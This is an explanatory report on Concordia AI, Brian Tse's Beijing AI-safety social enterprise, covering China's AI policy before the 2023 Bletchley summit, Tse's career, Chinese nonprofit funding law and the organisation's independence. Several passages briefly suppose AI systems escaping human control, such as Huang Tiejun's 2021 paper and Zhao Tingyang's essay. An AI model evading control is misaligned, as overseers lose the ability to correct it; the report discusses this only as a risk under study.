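# Concordia AI in China, from its founding to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

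## What is Concordia AI, and what did AI safety look like in China in 2020?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Brian Tse founded it around 2020 and still runs it. An early English name was Concordia Consulting. It also has an office in Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, his profile page at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank where he is a policy affiliate. Concordia remains active. In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Maxwell (2026) relayed a Politico report that a delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026.

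Concordia AI calls itself a "social enterprise". Tse used the term to introduce himself at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in remarks that Concordia AI printed in its newsletter. Nearly the same words appear in SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a Singapore government page, and in the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview. Such biographical notes usually repeat what their subject supplies, so their agreement confirms little. Wendell Wallach, the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), called Concordia "independent" and mentioned that he had known Tse for many years.

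The British government focused its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 on the gravest risks from the most capable AI systems. It invited China, which caused a good deal of controversy. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, told Wallach that influential people in 2023 were describing AI as a zero-sum contest and arguing that China did not care about the technology's risks. Testing that argument required someone who read the Chinese material, knew the Chinese scientists and could write for foreigners, and hardly anyone in Beijing did this for a living. Concordia, a small organisation, published an English-language report on the subject in October 2023, and says that Tse shared it with other people at the summit.

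### The basic terms

AI safety here means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. One example is testing whether a chatbot would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Several Chinese institutes now run such tests, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so an English reader cannot always tell which one a Chinese official means.

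Alignment (对齐), one part of safety, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers write down the values a model should follow, and the model refers to that document when a request raises an ethical question. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is.

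An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard AI example is a system that is far more capable than people and that they cannot control or switch off. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and leading Chinese academics signed it.

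Organisations like Concordia do field-building and take part in Track II dialogues. Field-building means creating a research community through courses, fellowships, events, funding and introductions. Concordia's lecture series on alignment for Chinese audiences is an example. A Track II dialogue brings together non-officials from different countries to discuss matters of state. If officials join in a private capacity, it becomes Track 1.5. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre at Tsinghua University that has long held such talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Kwan Yee Ng's AIGI profile page at Oxford University lists Track II dialogues on AI among Ng's duties at Concordia.

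### What officials worried about

Chinese AI policy in 2020 rested on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English within weeks, in *Full Translation*. It is primarily an industrial plan. Its drafters wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. They also set targets for the size of the core AI industry in each of those years, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

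The plan addresses risk, but as a secondary concern. It predicts that AI will change the structure of employment, strain legal and social theory, violate privacy and unsettle international norms. It calls for an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" and directs officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. A passage on international cooperation includes "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, but does not explain the phrase.

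Two sets of principles followed in the early summer of 2019. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter of the first, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of 25 May. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源), a state-backed research institute, led the release. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), BAAI unveiled the text with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Most of the fifteen principles concern topics such as fairness, consent, employment and openness, but the last encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human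 abilities. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

By 2019, leading Chinese universities, state institutes and an alliance of the country's largest technology companies had signed a text that treated superintelligence as a subject for research. Later arrivals therefore did not introduce the idea. However, only one of the text's fifteen clauses covered it, and the signatories committed no money to it.

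The second set of principles came on 17 June from a national expert committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had formed that March. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the text and lists the members, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua as chair, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and two company representatives. The eight principles cover fairness, privacy, accountability and control. The committee was vaguer about the distant future than the Beijing group, asking only for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", and did not mention AGI or superintelligence by name.

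When Zeng discussed the national principles with China Daily, he cited worries about deepfakes and AI's effect on society in general. Regulators had similar concerns. Singer and colleagues describe the officials' immediate priority in these years as "content security", meaning keeping AI output from undermining the information environment that the Communist Party manages. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to assess their systems, chiefly to prevent politically sensitive content.

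Singer and colleagues date the first significant appearance of catastrophic risk in Chinese policy to 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a requirement to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The earlier clauses, from 2019, had called only for study. In 2020, an official who cared about losing control of advanced AI could therefore cite a sentence or two of policy, but no programme.

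### The institutions, and the people who had already raised the alarm

China did not lack institutions that could take up the subject. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for the Chinese bodies best placed to work with the AI safety institutes that foreign governments had begun to create. They settled on five:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
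- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution;
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body;
- the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, which Xue Lan leads;
- BAAI, which dates from 2018.

All five have broader responsibilities. BAAI, for example, was among the first organisations in China to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The group of people involved was also small. Huang Tiejun sat on the national committee and has been both president and chairman of BAAI. Zeng Yi drafted the Beijing text and then also sat on the national committee.

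Huang had been thinking about machines more capable than people since at least 2015, when he wrote an article about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one and found no fundamental barrier to building it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that traces the views of three senior scientists, describes him as hopeful at the time, though he admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of AGI, one of the earliest substantial treatments by Chinese researchers. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that escapes control. The essay fairly describes the paper as muddled in places. For example, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as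 a feasible way to give AGI human values, then a paragraph later calls the same approach extremely difficult. The paper's three categories still roughly match a scheme that Western safety researchers had drawn up earlier.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China at Tsinghua in 1978, worried less about superintelligence than about the deep learning systems already in use, which he considered fragile, opaque and hard to control. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022. He dismissed the idea that people might misuse AI to create weapons, and regarded deepfake fraud as the present danger. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the risks.

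Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went furthest, treating superintelligence as an existential risk in a long essay. Ding introduced the essay to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*, an early issue of a weekly newsletter of translations. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* discusses the same problem. To survive, Zhao wrote, people would need boundless energy, so that they and the machines had no reason to compete for resources. Engineers would have to build in a device that destroys any system that tries to alter its own programming. Zhao's own political remedy was a new global order modelled on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", a concept he adapted from classical Chinese thought.

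Public statements like these may not reflect what Chinese experts believe, because experts do not openly contradict party guidelines and some may talk about AI risk mainly to appear farsighted. The newsletter essay takes both points seriously but doubts that the statements are a show for foreigners, since most were made on Chinese-language platforms or in speeches to Chinese audiences and were not promoted in English. Huang's 2015 article is hard to explain as fashion, because it appeared years before the subject brought anyone prestige.

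### What hardly existed

None of these men worked on the dangers of advanced AI full time. Huang ran an institute, Zhang and Zeng had other research, and Zhao was a philosopher with many interests. Around 2020, China had no organisation with staff whose main job was to work on the risk from advanced general-purpose systems.

The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from much later. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* said that a Chinese graduate who cares about AI risk had only "a handful" of jobs to choose from outside an underfunded doctoral track. The author, who had lived in Beijing, compared the work to a hobby. Even now, the largest state-backed institutions do not focus mainly on safety, and most of the independent groups have few staff or disclose little about their finances. The national body that China presents as its AI safety institute began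 in February 2025 as a network of people already employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and others. Chinese research on AI safety has grown noticeably over the past several years, so opportunities to work in the field were very probably even scarcer in 2020.

ChinaTalk's explanation has more to do with law and funding than with ideology. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities, and Chinese donors give mostly to education and health. A young researcher in London or San Francisco could join a small nonprofit and spend years on an unfashionable question, but Beijing had almost no such organisations. Singer and colleagues mention Concordia as an organisation that "began convening safety discussions in China", which is consistent with this gap but does not establish that Concordia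 was the first or only group to try to fill it.

### Timeline, 2018 to November 2023

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BAAI opens in Beijing | *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* |
| March 2019 | The Ministry of Science and Technology sets up a national expert committee on AI governance | New America |
| 25 May 2019 | BAAI and partners release the Beijing AI Principles | *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* |
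| 17 June 2019 | The national committee publishes eight governance principles | New America |
| Around 2020 | Brian Tse founds Concordia | Date approximate |
| 2021 | Huang Tiejun and six co-authors publish a paper on the risks of AGI | *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* |
| 2021 | The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes ethical norms that call for human control of AI | Singer and colleagues |
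| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4; Huang Tiejun signs | *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* |
| May 2023 | Chinese academics and industry leaders sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2023 | China issues the final version of its generative AI rules, less restrictive than the draft | Singer and colleagues |
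| October 2023 | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative; Chinese and Western scientists sign an open letter in Oxford | Singer and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Concordia publishes its first report on the state of AI safety in China | Concordia's own account |
| November 2023 | China joins the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration | Singer and colleagues |

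## How did Brian Tse come to found it?

Brian Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he worked on AI safety. He came to the subject through Tsinghua University, a hardware start-up and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement, strongest in Britain and the United States, that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much early AI safety work. Tse gave the fullest account of these years in an October 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The machine transcript garbles names ("GBT 2" for GPT-2), but the meaning is usually clear. Other sources support most of the steps he described, though several are profiles that probably repeat what he supplied. The interview is the only direct evidence for his advice to OpenAI and his work on Chinese ethics principles.

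### From banking to AI governance

Tse graduated from the University of Hong Kong, according to the host of the Carnegie Council podcast, and an older GovAI profile also lists periods of study at Harvard and Tsinghua. Neither gives dates. In the interview, Tse said he started in AI "about 10 years ago", so around 2015, at Tsinghua and at a start-up working on hardware for deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. He did not mention the bank listed in the SCAI profile. He recalled the excitement over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but said the questions it raised about governing AI interested him more.

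This account can be partly checked against *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists. The nonprofit had commissioned several weeks of research from an unnamed expert who had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, and worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and for an AI start-up in Beijing. Tse co-wrote the guide, so he is almost certainly the expert. The description also mentions projects on farm animal welfare and for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where GovAI began, so AI was apparently one of several causes he worked on at first.

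His interest in governance led him to Britain, where he became a GovAI policy affiliate and studied the governance of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. He also presented his work at DeepMind in London. His GovAI profile gives the subject of the presentation as international cooperation.

Tse was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies and nonprofits that discusses good practice. SCAI and the Bush China Foundation, an American group concerned with US-China relations, both list the post without dates. The Partnership had admitted Baidu in 2018 and hoped to add more Chinese members, so someone with contacts in Beijing would have been useful to it. According to SCAI, Tse also sat on the programme committees of safety workshops at two of the main AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI.

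### The argument for specialists who know both sides

Tse wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours guide with Benjamin Todd, one of the nonprofit's founders. *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) started from China's importance to the problems that effective altruists cared about, including AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Few people in the movement knew much about China. Organisations that wanted to understand it struggled to find anyone who knew the country, had contacts among its experts and understood how effective altruists set priorities. A handful of people with all three could therefore be very useful, and the guide recommended the career to readers who liked China and were better at the humanities than at mathematics.

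80,000 Hours has edited the guide since then, so some details may date from after 2018. The current version calls for at least ten people who have each spent three years or more living in China or studying the relevant subjects, about four of them on AI. Thirty or more people would have to try the career to produce those ten.

The guide opposed a campaign to promote effective altruism in China because first messages are hard to take back, and a government wary of grassroots groups might permanently blacklist an organisation. Early translations had also gone badly. The Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, while one rendering of "existential risk" (生存危机) closely resembled the name of a computer game (生化危机). If China was ever to have an equivalent movement, someone with a deep understanding of the country would have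 to write the material from scratch. They might quote Mozi, who taught concern for all people in about 400 BCE, instead of a modern Western philosopher. In the meantime, the guide favoured a few strong connections with Chinese experts.

They wrote mainly to benefit Western organisations. They advised readers to learn enough that these organisations would want their advice, and preferred Chinese candidates who were already active in the movement in the West. They said much less about what Chinese institutions might want from the arrangement. But they considered existing English material unsuitable for China, which counts against the idea that Tse set out simply to import it.

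The current text still includes a statement that no Chinese organisation works explicitly on long-term AI safety. That is no longer true, so the line probably dates from 2018. It describes the gap that Tse soon tried to fill. More people were exploring this kind of career by the time 80,000 Hours published a later guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*.

### What he told AI researchers in January 2019

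*Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) is a set of slides for a conference on beneficial AGI on 5 January 2019. Much of it consists of quotations from prominent Chinese figures. Tse adapted the title from a phrase in Chinese diplomacy, "community of shared future for mankind", which Xi Jinping, China's leader, uses for his vision of world order.

Tse used them to argue that Chinese experts took AGI seriously, that some feared it and that the country's leaders wanted to cooperate on AI. In a survey of AI researchers, the median Chinese estimate was that AI would exceed human performance in 28 years. Yao Xing, a vice president at Tencent, named AGI as one of three strategic directions for the company's AI lab. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, advised serious researchers not to touch "strong AI", which he thought would probably bring humanity's greatest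 survival crisis.

The quotations are good evidence that people could discuss the subject openly in China. But Tse had picked them to make a case, and a company's ambition to build AGI doesn't show that it worries about the result. Tse was more guarded about Chinese AI companies in a second talk later that year, to effective altruists. He said they cared much more about products and near-term profit than about theoretical research. The director of Tencent's AI lab, who was interested in ideas related to AGI, had just left for a university. Tse also thought China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capabilities.

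The January slides also list obstacles, including the confusion between safety and security in Chinese. Another, "competence vs consciousness", probably refers to the belief that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. Huang Tiejun and his co-authors shared that belief in 2021, whereas many Western safety researchers worry about what a highly capable system might do whether or not it is conscious.

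Tse proposed joint technical research, Chinese participation in bodies such as the Partnership on AI, closer ties between researchers, and work to connect different sets of ethical principles. He asked for support for an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, technical workshops and contact with researchers. He also suggested a Track II dialogue on AGI safety between China and the United States. Concordia later took up much of this programme, though the slides mention no plan for an organisation.

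### GPT-2 and the Beijing principles

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent passages of text, but at first withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to impersonate others, write misleading news or trick victims into revealing personal information. But withholding it also prevented outside researchers from examining the full model or testing defences against it, and would achieve little if another lab published an equivalent. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the rest of the year. Tse said in 2025 that around this time he had advised OpenAI, from outside the company, on the social implications of models like GPT-2 and on how to release them.

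In his second talk of 2019, Tse argued that malicious actors anywhere could have obtained the technology and used it in other countries, so Chinese and foreign labs should work out shared norms for publication. He described a seminar on research openness that the Partnership on AI had organised after the controversy. The participants did not decide whether the field should restrict publication, but agreed that if it did, review standards should be the same everywhere.

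Tse clearly knew the issue well but did not mention advising OpenAI in his prepared remarks. The Bush China Foundation's profile credits him with advising "some of the world's leading AI firms" without naming them. His claim to have advised OpenAI is plausible, but how much he influenced the company is unknown.

The evidence for his role in the Beijing AI Principles is similar. He told The Cognitive Revolution that after his time in Silicon Valley he returned to Beijing and worked with BAAI, "including developing one of the first AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions". He did not name the principles, but he almost certainly meant the Beijing ones, which came out on 25 May 2019. That was little more than three months after the announcement of GPT-2, so either the two jobs overlapped or he gave the events slightly out of order.

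Tse was at least well prepared for the work. One of his January slides compares the safety clauses in several Chinese texts, including the Harmonious AI Principles and a Tencent framework under which developers should ensure that any future AGI serves humanity's interests. However, Zeng Yi was the lead drafter of the Beijing text, and what Tse contributed is unclear. In the second talk, Tse praised it as China's most significant contribution on the need to avoid a malicious AI race, without mentioning that he had worked on it. He added that, as he understood it, Chinese thinkers had been reading and discussing Western sources, and that the Asilomar AI Principles (guidelines from a 2017 conference in California), Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings had all had a "meaningful influence" on them.

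### Why he founded it, and when

Tse said he founded Concordia to bridge "these different worlds", meaning the places he had worked in China, Britain and Silicon Valley, and to build a more cohesive global conversation on AI safety. He gave this reason about five years later, in an interview with a sympathetic host, Nathan Labenz, who had also moderated the second talk in 2019. But Tse had been making the same case since 2018, so he did not invent the reason afterwards. His career summary in the interview leaves out effective altruism, the setting for much of his early writing and speaking.

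The 2019 talk suggests a more specific motive, fear of a race. Tse argued that labs under competitive pressure might neglect safety, and gave the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make them look bad beside competitors. His most ambitious proposal was that leading AI labs consider adopting the policies in the OpenAI Charter, whose Chinese version he wrote. OpenAI promised in the charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI, and to help it instead.

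Tse left out of the talk industrial espionage, the links between China's civilian and military sectors, and civil liberties, explaining that he could not do them justice in a short presentation. Sceptics of cooperation would raise these subjects first. One member of the audience asked how anyone could make progress without the Communist Party's support. Tse objected to the assumption that government involvement is bad. He said that if Tsinghua organised a safety conference with official backing, researchers could still work together there.

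Tse probably founded Concordia in the second half of 2019 or in 2020. Neither the interview nor the profiles give the year, and he said only that it was "around that time", meaning the period of his work with BAAI. The second talk took place after the Beijing principles came out in May 2019, and its introduction describes him as an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute but does not mention an organisation of his own. A company registration could settle the date, but the profiles do not identify a registered company.

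### From Concordia Consulting to Concordia AI

The change of English name is also hard to date exactly. The older GovAI profile and *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on an effective altruism forum about the October 2023 report, both use "Concordia Consulting". SCAI was using "Concordia AI" by 4 December 2023, and so does *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of the organisation's newsletter. The organisation may have adopted the new name before October, since the forum post could have kept a familiar one.

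The Chinese name, 安远, is not a translation of the English one. The first character means safe or peaceful and also begins 安全 ("safety"), and the second means far or distant. Together they suggest something like "long-term safety", though this is a literal reading, not the organisation's own explanation. *Concordia* is Latin for harmony. Tse ended his second talk in 2019 with the Chinese doctrine of "harmony in diversity", which he compared to John F. Kennedy's hope for a world where rival powers could compete peacefully. That idea may have influenced the English name, but he does not make the connection in the interview or in either talk.

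## What kind of organisation is it, and who pays for it?

Concordia AI calls itself a "social enterprise", a term that does not specify its legal form. A social enterprise sells goods or services and uses the income for a social purpose. Britain has a special legal form for this, the community interest company, but China has no national equivalent. Founders in China register either an ordinary company or one of the nonprofit forms that the civil affairs authorities supervise. They can then apply for certification from an industry body or, in some cities, a local scheme, but this does not change the organisation's legal form.

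Concordia's legal form is uncertain. In Concordia's second report on AI safety in China, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) call the organisation a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in the country that focuses on AI safety and governance, but they do not name the certifier or give the legal form. The Bush China Foundation describes Concordia as a "Beijing-based startup", which suggests a company, though people use the word loosely. Concordia also charges consulting fees, but Chinese nonprofits can charge for services too.

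### The two laws of 2016

The form matters because two laws from 2016 affect who can give money to a Chinese organisation and on what terms. The first, the Charity Law, gave charities a clearer legal status, tax incentives and fundraising rules. In return, they had to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Chinese philanthropy had grown quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and corruption scandals had damaged public trust in it. According to ChinaTalk, the government wanted private money for health, education and poverty relief, but did not want charities to become independent centres of political organisation.

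ChinaTalk illustrates the government's attitude with Article 4, which places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), an article on a small business news site, attributes that wording to a 2023 amendment to the law. The legislature passed the amendment in late December, about eight weeks after the Bletchley summit. The clause therefore cannot have influenced Tse's choice of legal form around 2020, although the government already supervised charities then.

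The Overseas NGO Law probably matters more for AI safety, because so much of the field's money is in the West. It gives a foreign nonprofit two ways to work in China or pay for work there:

1. It can open a representative office. For this it needs a Chinese government body as its sponsor, and it must register with the public-security authorities.
2. It can run a temporary activity with a Chinese partner, which files the plan with the same authorities. The money has to pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately.

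A foreign nonprofit that uses neither route may not pay anyone in China to act on its behalf.

Article 16 of the law limits the choice of partner to state bodies, official mass organisations, public institutions (such as most universities) and registered social organisations. Companies are not on the list. If Concordia is a company, a foundation in San Francisco without a Chinese office could not name it as the partner and send it a grant. The foundation would have to use a university or similar body as an intermediary.

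This law does not cover foreign companies, so a business in Singapore could buy advice from Concordia under an ordinary contract. An organisation funded by fees therefore avoids most of the difficulty. That would have been a sensible reason to set up a social enterprise, but this is an inference from the law, and Tse has not given it as an explanation.

The law changed how other Chinese nonprofits were funded. ChinaTalk cites Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, who found that within a few years many of them went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from Chinese sources.

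### How much Chinese donors give

Chinese donors could not easily make up the difference for an unfashionable cause. ChinaTalk compares charitable giving in the two countries in 2023:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total donations | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from foundations | not given | 19% |

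The Chinese numbers come from *Giving China 2024*, a study by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and a firm called Yishan Data, according to EconoTimes. *Giving China 2024* estimates donations of money and goods to social organisations and Red Cross bodies at 151 billion yuan, including 115.6 billion from companies and 33.9 billion from individuals. The American numbers match those in *Giving USA*, an annual estimate that includes donations to churches. The two totals do not measure quite the same thing, so the 27-fold gap is only a rough comparison.

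Health received 37% of Chinese donations and education 25%. Scientific research got 14.6 billion yuan, a little under 10%, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. ChinaTalk cites Forbes's count of 539 billionaires in China and remarks that one or two could fund a sizeable field if they took an interest.

Two other claims in the essay have weaker support. Nick Corvino, who wrote it, gives his own estimate of $250–600 million a year for Western AI safety philanthropy. He also says independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". That may well be right, but as EconoTimes points out, the available figures do not measure what independent groups receive. They also do not show the budget of any single organisation, such as Concordia.

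### What Concordia discloses

The best evidence on Concordia's income is the conflict-of-interest statement in its 2024 report. Zhou, Ng and Tse write that Concordia is independent and that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. They disclose consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore" and say this work was unrelated to the report.

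They deserve some credit for volunteering this, since foreign readers would otherwise not have known that Concordia took money from companies in the region. But they do not name the clients or give amounts, dates or the share of income that came from fees. Nor do they mention grants or donations from foundations and individuals. Consulting might have paid for nearly everything or for very little. The statement dates from May 2024, six months after the summit, and they do not say how much of the consulting took place before the summit.

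Chinese companies pay for help with AI safety in the broad sense. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that a company must get onto a government list before it launches an AI product to the public, and that vendors offer to handle the filing. More than 6,000 companies are now on the list. The article describes the recent market, and nothing connects Concordia with that kind of paperwork.

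### What the grant records can show

Three Western funders are obvious places to look for grants to Concordia AI, because they supported much of the AI safety work in these years and moved in the same circles as Tse. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. The Long-Term Future Fund is part of EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds within effective altruism.

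Web searches for Concordia's name turn up no grant from Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is weak evidence that neither funded it, because a search could miss a grant to Concordia Consulting, to Tse personally or to an intermediary, and the funders' own records have gaps.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects* records about $1.77 million for translating writing on effective altruism and existential risk, an area in which Concordia also worked. The recipients translated into French, German, Japanese, Vietnamese, Arabic and other languages, but Chinese is not listed. This programme is therefore unlikely to have paid for Concordia's translations, though that does not rule out funding from Open Philanthropy's other programmes.

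The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes only "most" of the recommendations from a funding round, so an organisation missing from its list may still have been funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's public record has a larger gap, because public reports became optional for its grantees in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). The fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022, a period when Concordia was active. The fund made 327 grants in that time, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish a report on their grants.

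Money also moved between these funds. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor may therefore not be listed alongside the organisation that spent the money. It is unclear how much of Concordia's early work, if any, foreign philanthropists paid for.

### The staff

Concordia's size before the summit is also unknown. Zhou, Ng and Tse thank "the entire Concordia AI team" and, separately, a network of affiliates and collaborators who reviewed parts of the 2024 report, but give no headcount. A few staff biographies are public, though most omit the dates they worked there.

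Kwan Yee Ng trained in both the West and China, much as Tse's career guide had recommended. According to AIGI, Ng studied international relations at the London School of Economics and took a master's degree at Peking University as a Yenching Scholar. Ng was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of Western thinking on existential risk, then worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of relations with the United States. Tse, another of Concordia's senior people, had also been an affiliate of the Oxford institute.

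Julia Chen, a former employee, came to Concordia from industry. She grew up in Britain, speaks advanced Mandarin and spent six years in Beijing working at ByteDance, Amazon Web Services and Concordia. Jason Zhou was the 2024 report's first-named author.

These people could work in both English and Chinese. Tse had written the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, and Concordia published in English for foreign readers and ran a Chinese-language account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. But this sample is small and weighted towards people with international careers, since colleagues who worked mainly with Chinese universities and companies would be harder to find in English.

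### Independence from the Chinese state

Concordia denies receiving government money, and no known document contradicts this. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, counted it among the "non-governmental Chinese institutions" at Bletchley. Both statements are Concordia's own, but it would be strange for a state body to call itself non-governmental in front of the diplomats and researchers who had just met its staff.

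Even without state money, Concordia may depend on the state's goodwill. The largest institutions in Chinese AI safety are government bodies or have government backing, and a small group in Beijing can hardly avoid dealing with them. In June 2023, for example, Concordia co-hosted a forum at BAAI's annual conference.

Tse's ties to the Chinese state became closer after the summit. By May 2024 Concordia was advertising a post as "deputy chief expert" on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a national industry body with close links to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. GovAI now lists him there as "Expert Member", so either the post changed or one of the titles is imprecise. His current profile also says he advises the World AI Conference, a government-backed event in Shanghai, on governance, and serves as an AI specialist at a national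 think tank under the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies.

None of these positions appears in the profile of Tse that SCAI published on 4 December 2023, a month after the summit. That is consistent with later appointments, though short biographies leave things out. The positions are poor evidence of his standing with officials in 2020 or 2022.

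Seats on such committees give Tse a reason not to offend the people who invited him, but they do not put Concordia under official direction. Governments everywhere appoint outside experts. Tse also sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety and was previously part of the consultative network of the UN's advisory body on AI.

### Independence from foreign funders and from clients

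Concordia's denial covers governments and political groups, but it has made no equivalent statement about foreign philanthropy, including private foundations. Tse's affiliation with GovAI and Ng's fellowship at Oxford are documented, but these career ties do not show that anyone in the West paid for Concordia. Even if such a grant came to light, it would not show whose views Concordia represented.

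The only outside income Concordia acknowledges comes from client companies, and this creates a conflict of interest. Zhou, Ng and Tse judged the safety practices of Chinese AI developers for a foreign audience while their employer took fees from companies in China. They promised objective analysis, and the 2024 report is at least not flattering to the developers. They found that the developers who had recently disclosed safety measures appeared to have "taken little action on frontier AI safety". They wrote that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures. When an executive at the financial technology company Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, they warned that nobody could independently verify the figure.

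An organisation that wrote to please the Chinese AI industry would probably have left these passages out. But DeepSeek and Ant Group might not be clients, and a paying client might have been treated more gently or not mentioned at all. Outsiders cannot check this without a client list.

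## Which Western safety texts did it bring into Chinese, and how?

Brian Tse is credited as the translator of one Western safety text, the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in English in April 2018. There is less evidence of translations by Concordia itself. An employee said in 2022 that the organisation had translated a number of works on alignment, but did not name them. Concordia may also have helped with Chinese editions of well-known books on AI risk, but no known publisher's page, preface or statement by the organisation confirms this.

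### What Tse did and what Concordia did

OpenAI credited Tse at the bottom of the Chinese translation of its charter, and the credit was still there in January 2023. The translation is undated, but Tse was already urging other labs to adopt the charter's policies in 2019, so he probably translated it in 2018 or 2019, before he founded Concordia or at about the same time.

Tse's older GovAI profile says he was also "advising several AI authors on publishing in China", but does not name them. The profile already describes him as head of Concordia Consulting, so he may have advised them either independently or through the new organisation.

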